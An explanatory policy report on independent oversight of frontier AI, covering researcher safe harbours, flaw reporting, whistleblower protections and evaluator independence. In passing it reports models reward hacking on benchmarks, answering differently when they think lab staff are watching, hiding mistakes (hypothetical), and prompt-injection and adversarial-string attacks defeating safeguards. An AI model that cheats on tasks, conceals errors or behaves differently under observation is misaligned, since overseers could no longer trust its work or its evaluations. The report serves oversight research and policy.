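A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two such promises. The legal safe harbour would commit a company to give up its right to sue over the research and to waive any terms that forbade it. The technical safe harbour would commit the company to try not to suspend researchers' accounts, to offer a transparent appeal, and to restore any account it had suspended by mistake.

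In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid harming users and stop testing if they came across private data.

The proposal depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research in 2024, but each reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide this. A company could therefore withdraw its protection because it disliked the findings. Longpre and colleagues wanted the researcher's conduct to be judged afterwards against published rules and, if necessary, in court.

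This also answers the objection that criminals would pose as researchers, since they would have to show they had followed the rules. It works less well for account bans, because an automatic filter has to act before anyone can find out what a user did with the answers.

A company can waive its own legal claims against researchers, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from charging them. In some places, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. CyberScoop notes that the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research. That policy may not cover research into whether a model gives dangerous advice, because such advice is not obviously a security flaw.

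More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53, which California passed later that year, did not create a safe harbour for outside researchers.

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that any company can adopt. It is unclear which leading developers have adopted it.

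By late 2026, the major developers had channels for reporting security flaws, but researchers were much less certain about other kinds of testing. Someone who finds a way into another customer's account can report it through OpenAI's bounty programme, but someone who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon cannot be as sure of protection, even though that flaw may be more important. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit such work under ethical oversight.

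### Getting a flaw report to the right people

The established practice among security researchers is to tell a company about a flaw privately, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. In 2025 Longpre and co-authors proposed adapting this practice to general-purpose AI, with standard reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way to pass each report to everyone affected, including other developers.

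*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 existing reporting channels run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a nonprofit that works on cybersecurity, had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that the companies' channels existed. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, although members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share some vulnerabilities.

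They built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to address these problems. The person reporting a flaw first indicates whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the person fills in as few as six required fields and chooses who should receive the report. The tool can then send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

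This removes much of the paperwork, but it cannot make a company respond or stop the company from closing the reporter's account. The researchers have not measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they still consider safe harbours essential.

### What ordinary access can reveal

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in early December 2026, is a good example of public testing. It covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score without properly doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the reward hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

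Google did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's open models. These differences would be useful to a customer choosing a model, who probably could not have learned them from the companies' own system cards, which use different tests.

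TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* cites Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a cheating rate of very nearly 0%, because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 such chances would cheat about eight times.

Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. Grok's rate on CheatBench was 78%. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok on both trackers, and this agreement is better evidence than either tracker's percentages.

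A tracker of released models cannot show how an unreleased one behaves or whether a company's training rewarded cheating. A low score might also mean the model recognised the test. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, but it also sells services to several of the companies it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

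The terms of service also make some of these tests much easier to repeat than others. Any customer can give a model ordinary work and check whether it cheats. But to confirm Gray Swan's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, a graduate student would have to send many requests that the terms forbid.

### Academic access and open models

Several developers have programmes that give selected researchers free or deeper access. Harrington and Vermeulen object that because the developers decide who gets access, they can favour projects that suit their own priorities or pose little commercial threat. They recommend that policymakers create a programme in which an independent body chooses the researchers.

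Longpre and colleagues describe a system in which a university, nonprofit or government research programme would review a researcher's proposal and give the researcher a key to the company's models. The company could trace any misuse to that institution, which would be responsible for it. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

The EU's Digital Services Act also sets a legal precedent by letting researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. The research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics have used it to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. The law may cover AI built into a large platform, but that would not give researchers access to every frontier model.

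Under mediated access, a company might work with only a few institutions and leave out its critics, and a university held responsible for any misuse might reject risky but valuable projects. Programmes limited to academics would also exclude journalists and many campaign groups. A safe harbour protects anyone who follows the rules, but it does not give them deeper access, so researchers need both a safe harbour and mediated access.

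Researchers can avoid most of these restrictions by using open-weight models. They have no account to lose and no rate limit, and can examine the model's internals. The model also stays the same, so others can repeat the experiment years later. A licence may still impose conditions. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

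Work on open models sometimes reveals flaws in closed ones. In 2023 Gray Swan's founders and their colleagues used open models to develop strings of seemingly random characters that defeated safeguards, and found that the strings also worked on several companies' closed chatbots. But researchers can't reliably estimate how often closed models fail by testing open ones, which generally did worse in Gray Swan's tests. Studying Llama also doesn't reveal what filters OpenAI uses or what its unreleased models can do.

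### The right-to-warn letter

Employees may know these things but have much more to lose by talking about them. On June 4, 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this, some of them anonymously. As Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reported, they asked companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism about risks
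- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture in which current and former staff can criticise the company openly
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated. A company that cuts its safety testing from six weeks to one may endanger the public without breaking any law. An employee who revealed this could be fired and lose in court.

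The letter asked for an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It accepted that staff should use this process before going public, once companies had set up an adequate version, and that they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

### What whistleblower laws cover

Legislators have since closed part of this gap. SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law. In the EU, the general whistleblowing directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and the AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool. A bipartisan group of US senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would go further than either law in some respects, but it is still a proposal.

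| Rules | Whom they protect | What they may report | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company |
| EU directive | Current and former staff, contractors and job applicants, among others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company and public authorities, and in limited cases the public |
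| Proposed US act | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could allow theft of AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

SB 53's main weakness is its narrow definition of an employee. A researcher who trains models may see a danger as clearly as the safety team does, but may not count as responsible for managing it, as the definition requires. The definition also appears to exclude contracted evaluators. Employees outside the definition can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

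SB 53's other weakness is its high threshold for catastrophic risk, which only a danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage meets. An engineer who believes a chatbot is pushing a few vulnerable users towards suicide would have to find some other law the company had broken. The proposed federal act has no such threshold, so it would cover many more dangers that break no law.

### One disclosure, step by step

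Suppose an engineer at a large developer in California helps run the system that monitors its AI agents. She discovers that the monitor for an unreleased model was off for three weeks. The company promises in its published safety framework to monitor all such models.

1. **Internal channel.** SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously. The company must update her every month on its investigation, and its officers and directors must see such reports at least quarterly. If only three people knew about the gap, though, her managers may easily guess who reported it.
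2. **Regulator.** She does not have to wait for the company to finish and can go straight to the state attorney general. Her case is fairly simple because a company that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. If the framework had not mentioned monitoring, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the gap created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which is much harder to show.
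3. **Press.** SB 53 does not protect her if she gives the story to a newspaper. The company could fire her and sue her for breaching her contract or revealing trade secrets.

If the company fires her after the first or second step, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her in court, but she may have to wait a long time for a judgment and find another job in a small industry.

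In Europe, the law might protect her even at the third step, public disclosure. The EU directive covers it if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. An engineer employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on the directive.

### What a departing employee can say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He later told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used phrases like "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

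Coxon could share his opinions and describe the mood inside the company, but publishing test results or training methods would have been much riskier because confidentiality agreements normally continue after an employee leaves. His most concrete example of dangerous behaviour, the hacking by OpenAI's agents, was already public. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he was worried about what the company might do under greater pressure.

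Coxon's resignation is therefore good evidence of what some staff believe, but little evidence about any particular model. The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, was at least as informative. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both Coxon and Hubinger said that current models do not threaten human extinction.

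Money can also affect what people say when they leave. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would not have started to vest until six, so he had less to lose than people who stay longer. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

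OpenAI responded to the right-to-warn letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline, its board's safety committee and other ways for staff to raise concerns. It also argued that it had to protect its technology from unauthorised disclosures that could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI.

This is a serious argument. A single leaked document could show hackers how to evade a monitor or help a rival copy a training method, and nobody can take the document back. An employee who sees only part of a project may also misunderstand it. The engineer in the example might not know that another team was watching the same model with a different tool.

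The security argument is much weaker against telling a regulator, who can receive the details in confidence and ask the company for its side. It also does not justify banning criticism that contains no secrets, such as Coxon's. The hardest cases are those where the company and the regulator both know about a danger and do nothing. The letter's signatories wanted staff to be able to go public when other processes had failed, but an employee and a company will often disagree about whether those processes have failed.

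## Whether evaluators are independent and competent

Researchers and employees who act alone can reveal only some of what an AI company knows. To learn the rest, the public depends on evaluators to whom the company has given access. Their work is useful only if they can recognise a serious problem and are willing to report it.

### Six questions about independence

"Independence" covers several things, and it is easier to check them one at a time:

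- who selects the evaluator
- who pays it
- who controls what it can see
- who can end the relationship
- what else it sells
- where its staff come from and where they go next

An evaluator can do well on most of these and still have a serious problem with one. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies progress in AI, introduced a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, when no earlier model had scored above 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the test, because Epoch had agreed in writing not to reveal this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI also had many of the problems and solutions and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score but said Epoch could not vouch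 for it until it had tested the model on a separate set of problems. The funding may not have affected the result, but readers had no chance to take it into account.

The worry that an evaluator's other business with a company could compromise its independence is older than AI. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, but AI evaluators have no such rule.

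Developers can also limit what evaluators learn by making staff afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC article carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators will learn less from staff who are afraid, even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals.

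When a model is unreleased, its developer nearly always selects the evaluator, controls the evaluator's access and can end the relationship. The main types of evaluator differ more in their funding, other business and staff than in this dependence on the developer.

| Type | Who pays | What else it sells | Where staff come from and go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research nonprofits | Mostly foundations and individual donors | Usually little | Often from AI companies, and sometimes back to them |
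| Accounting and consulting firms | The company under evaluation | Advice and help with installing AI, sometimes the same company's | Consulting, accounting and the technology industry |
| Specialist start-ups | Clients and investors | Security testing and tools, often for developers | Universities and AI companies |
| Universities | Governments, foundations, their own funds and sometimes companies | Little, though professors may consult | Many graduate students later join AI companies |

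### METR's donors and its conflict policy

METR is funded mainly by donors and has not accepted funding from AI companies, including those it evaluates. It also refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. The supporters it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR does not depend on a developer's goodwill, at least financially.

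METR accepts large amounts of free computing from developers, as it did when it investigated OpenAI's July incident. It uses the computing for tests and research, so the arrangement doesn't enrich anyone at METR, but a developer could make METR's work much harder by withdrawing access.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a sensible test. Staff write down the full details of a conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust" in the result. METR tries to remove conflicts where it can and promises to disclose the rest in its reports.

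Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies this test to METR and similar groups. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a body that evaluated oil companies under such an arrangement.

The writer Kevin Bass made a more specific accusation in September 2026, alleging that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund METR through two grant-makers, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify the claim, cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a nonprofit. That stake could be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz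 replied that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving.

METR's funding page names neither grant-maker, but the list is incomplete and gives no amounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing a similar list.

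METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in its reviews, which suggests that it isn't protecting the company's share price. Its need for good relations with AI companies is a more likely source of bias.

Anthropic still controls METR's access. It has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is the highest of three access levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without permission, while those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level, which implies that Accenture is at a lower one. A company that can move evaluators between levels can reward the agreeable ones, unless it publishes its criteria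 for doing so.

Many of METR's staff used to work for the companies it assesses. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that Joe Benton joined from Anthropic. These former employees know how the companies train models, which is a large part of why METR is good at its job, but they may also have friends there or hope to go back.

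### Accenture, a paid evaluator

Accenture has a much more obvious conflict. Anthropic pays it to evaluate Claude, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture. *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (Constellation Research, 2025) reports that Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants to promote and install Claude, and that it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days earlier. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that by September 2026 Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

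Suppose Accenture's evaluators found that Claude sometimes hides its mistakes when it works on a company's accounts. By publishing a full report, they would be warning Accenture's own clients about a product its consultants had installed for them. The evaluators might publish it anyway, but their colleagues would have strong reasons to ask for softer wording.

Accenture fails the condition in the researchers' public letter that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Other large firms would struggle to meet it too, since Deloitte and PwC are also Anthropic partners.

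Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so it can survive losing an evaluation contract more easily than a start-up. It knows how businesses use AI, which Anthropic gives as a reason for choosing it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, it also plans to evaluate other developers, and it could compare them if its contracts allowed this. But unless Accenture separates the evaluators' pay and management from Claude sales, readers should treat a favourable report with caution.

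### Start-ups and universities

Specialist evaluators often depend on fees for income. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price and refuses work if payment depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. These are good rules, but Apollo has few potential clients among frontier developers, and losing one would hurt its business. Its refusal to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 when it had too little time is therefore more reassuring than its written policy.

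Gray Swan, which sells services to companies it ranks, has a similar conflict, but outsiders can at least repeat many of its tests.

Universities have the most established conflict-of-interest rules. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025), for example, requires researchers to avoid or mitigate real and perceived conflicts. Tenured professors can also upset a developer without losing their salaries. But academics still depend on developers for access, and some, like Kevin Klyman of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, move into industry. Professors who have to teach, and whose students need publishable results, are also poorly suited to confidential evaluations that must start within days.

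### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this market.

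They studied 473 plants. A random selection of 240 kept the old arrangement, while the other 233 had new rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
3. Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the readings to check them.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

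Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to incorrectly report a reading as legal. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

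Some auditors worked under both arrangements, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system gave ordinary auditors a reason to lie, rather than only attracting dishonest people. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or spot checks.

### What would work for frontier AI

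Central payment would be the easiest of these changes to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their size, and a board they did not control could hire the evaluators. The money is available, since Anthropic alone plans to invest at least $200 million a year. The company has also said it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run.

Random assignment is harder when there are only about six leading developers and perhaps as few evaluators able to examine them closely. An expert on biological weapons can't stand in for an expert on models' internal workings, and every evaluator in the pool would have to be fit to handle every developer's secrets. But even a random choice among a few evaluators would help. If three organisations could do a particular job, a developer would have only a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, and an evaluator would gain little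 by pleasing the developer.

Spot checks would work for only part of an evaluation. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but nobody has an equally reliable instrument for detecting misalignment. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests, regrade some transcripts and confirm simple facts, such as whether a monitor was switched on. Even these limited checks would have caught the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no".

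Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish the worst polluters, which probably explains why they cut their emissions most. Making evaluators more honest may change AI companies' behaviour less if nobody can penalise a company for a bad result.

### Assurance levels, AEF-1 and licences

Outsiders need to know how much confidence an evaluation justifies, as well as what it concluded. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how far an auditor can check the company's claims instead of trusting them. (They are separate from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.)

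- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, so it depends less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted and covers a wider range of systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** can rule out significant deception by the company.

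The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR admitted that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them. If the review carried an AAL-1 label, readers would know this before they reached the conclusion.

The levels describe an audit, not the auditor. For auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends:

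- compulsory disclosure of financial relationships
- standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor
- waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction

A waiting period would keep someone like Benton away from Anthropic's models when Benton's knowledge of them was most useful. Because the field has so few experts, it would be better to let such people advise their colleagues but bar them from writing the conclusions about a former employer.

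AEF-1 is a more modest standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that also wrote the public letter on embedded evaluation. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. According to METR's *Careers*, METR contributed to it, so evaluators are helping to write the rules that others will judge them by. That is normal in a young profession, but it gives the rules little authority over an evaluator that ignores them. A developer can also meet the minimum for access and still withhold what an evaluator needs to answer a difficult question.

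Accreditation would add outside enforcement. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certifying auditors by level and specialty, with an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw certificates. This body would be a nonprofit, and the government would approve its standards. The proposal follows the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect accounting firms.

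Licensing goes further, because it gives a private body a legal role. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants and require companies to buy oversight from competing, licensed private regulators. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. The pending FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a government-licensed verifier.

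Competition could make licensed verifiers faster and more inventive than a government office. It could also repeat Gujarat's mistake if developers choose and pay their verifiers and prefer the most lenient. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government checks verifiers' work often enough to find the bad verifiers.

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until May 2026, objects to a proposed testing body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicting that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead. Delay is a real drawback, and large companies can afford compliance better than small ones. But a body that accredits evaluators doesn't have to approve each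 model, so his objection applies mainly to schemes that make a company wait for a certificate before release.

### Finding enough people who can do the work

METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It competes for them directly with AI companies, as its founder explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. It offers base salaries comparable to theirs but cannot match the shares they also give their staff.

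An audit team needs a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because a team cannot audit work that none of its members understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they form consortia or hire subcontractors.

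Strict rules on independence make the shortage of competent evaluators worse. Excluding everyone who recently worked for a developer, every firm that sells AI services and every group with donors who hold AI shares would leave very few people who know how to inspect a frontier training run. Regulators will probably have to accept some conflicts of interest, and should insist most firmly on the rules that exclude few experts, such as disclosure and central payment.

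They could also test evaluators directly by planting known flaws in ten models, mixing these with ten clean models and asking an evaluator to identify the flawed ones. An evaluator that found eight with one false alarm would deserve more trust than one that found three. Planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones, but the results would be better evidence of competence than a certificate that checked only procedures.

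### "Pseudoscience" and effective altruism

Sacks has also attacked the evaluators themselves. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that he dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The word comes from Sacks's post of September 18, 2026, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, in which he complained more about power than about statistics. He predicted that "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company would control what models could say and go to the press whenever they did not get their way. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Many of its supporters want to slow AI because they fear it could cause human extinction.

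Xataka notes that METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both close to the movement, and Bak-Coleman found that other members of the AI Evaluator Forum have similar links. People who already believe that AI may kill everyone could read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger, and a group that shares this belief may not notice the bias.

But evaluators are hardly unfireable when Apollo Research's term at OpenAI is four months and the companies control every evaluator's access. METR, the main target of this criticism, has also repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's current models is low. Sacks expects evaluators to exaggerate danger, while Bass accuses METR of going easy on Anthropic. Both biases may exist, but they would push a report in opposite directions, so readers can't tell from METR's ties alone whether its conclusions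 are too harsh or too soft. Giving the same evidence to a second evaluator with different backers would be a better check.

In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that companies must make their own products safe or step aside for people who can. Few evaluators would disagree that companies have this responsibility, but someone still has to check whether they have met it, and OpenAI's own tests missed serious misbehaviour in 2026. Sacks also has a financial interest, having invested in SpaceX, which is now one of the developers that have promised to hire auditors.

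### Professional auditors' case for accreditation

Accountants and security assessors complain that the White House Accord does not define a qualified evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An assessment firm might agree to a narrow scope, or review controls it had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful ones.

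Schellman and A-LIGN would both benefit from such rules. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses. Accreditation could also shut out small nonprofits that lack the paperwork but know far more about frontier models. The argument is still right about scope and conflicts, and Desai concedes that assurance professionals don't automatically qualify to assess every part of an AI system. Separate certificates would solve most of the problem, because an accounting firm could check whether a company followed its procedures while a technical evaluator examined the model.

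### Whether the tests are good enough to certify anything

Even an independent expert may lack a reliable test. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Transluce found in August 2026 that when models believed they were talking to an employee of an AI lab, their answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

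Working inside a company may help evaluators, because they can watch a model do ordinary work. It also brings a risk that Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls "cultural capture". Evaluators who share an office and socialise with the staff may find it harder to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

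The doubts about testing are a good reason not to certify a model as "safe". METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. But evaluators can already verify many narrower claims, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitors covered all internal use, and whether anyone removed a bad result. A certificate could list those claims, state the assurance level, and expire when the company changes the model.

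## Who decides whether a risk is acceptable

An evaluator may be able to measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous procedure and how often its safeguards fail. These findings help people estimate the risk, meaning how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. Whether to accept the risk is a separate decision, which also depends on what people would gain from the model, who would suffer the harm and whether they had any say in the decision.

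Older industries often separate estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable by fixing a limit in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers estimate the risk, and others can compare their figure with the limit.

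AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model gives "meaningful" help to someone making a weapon. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards, but the threshold does not specify how likely a disaster would have to be before the developer stopped.

### How much evidence is enough

Estimating a risk also involves value judgements, according to what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, they should require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of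 a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument to earlier stages of research, including the choice of method and the interpretation of data. A test can find an effect that isn't there (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Unless researchers use a better test or a larger sample, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

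Douglas's main case is dioxin, a toxic chemical. In one study, researchers gave it to groups of 50 female rats, and the group on the lowest dose did not have significantly more cancer than the rats given none. Some scientists took this as a sign that small doses are safe. Others replied that 50 rats are too few to reveal a 1% increase in cancer, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Both readings were plausible. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

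AI evaluators face similar choices. Suppose novices do better with a model than without it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 8% of the time if the model gave no help. The evaluators would report a significant effect under a 10% standard but not under the usual 5% standard. The stricter standard makes them more likely to miss a dangerous model and less likely to delay a harmless one, and they can't use statistics to decide which mistake is worse.

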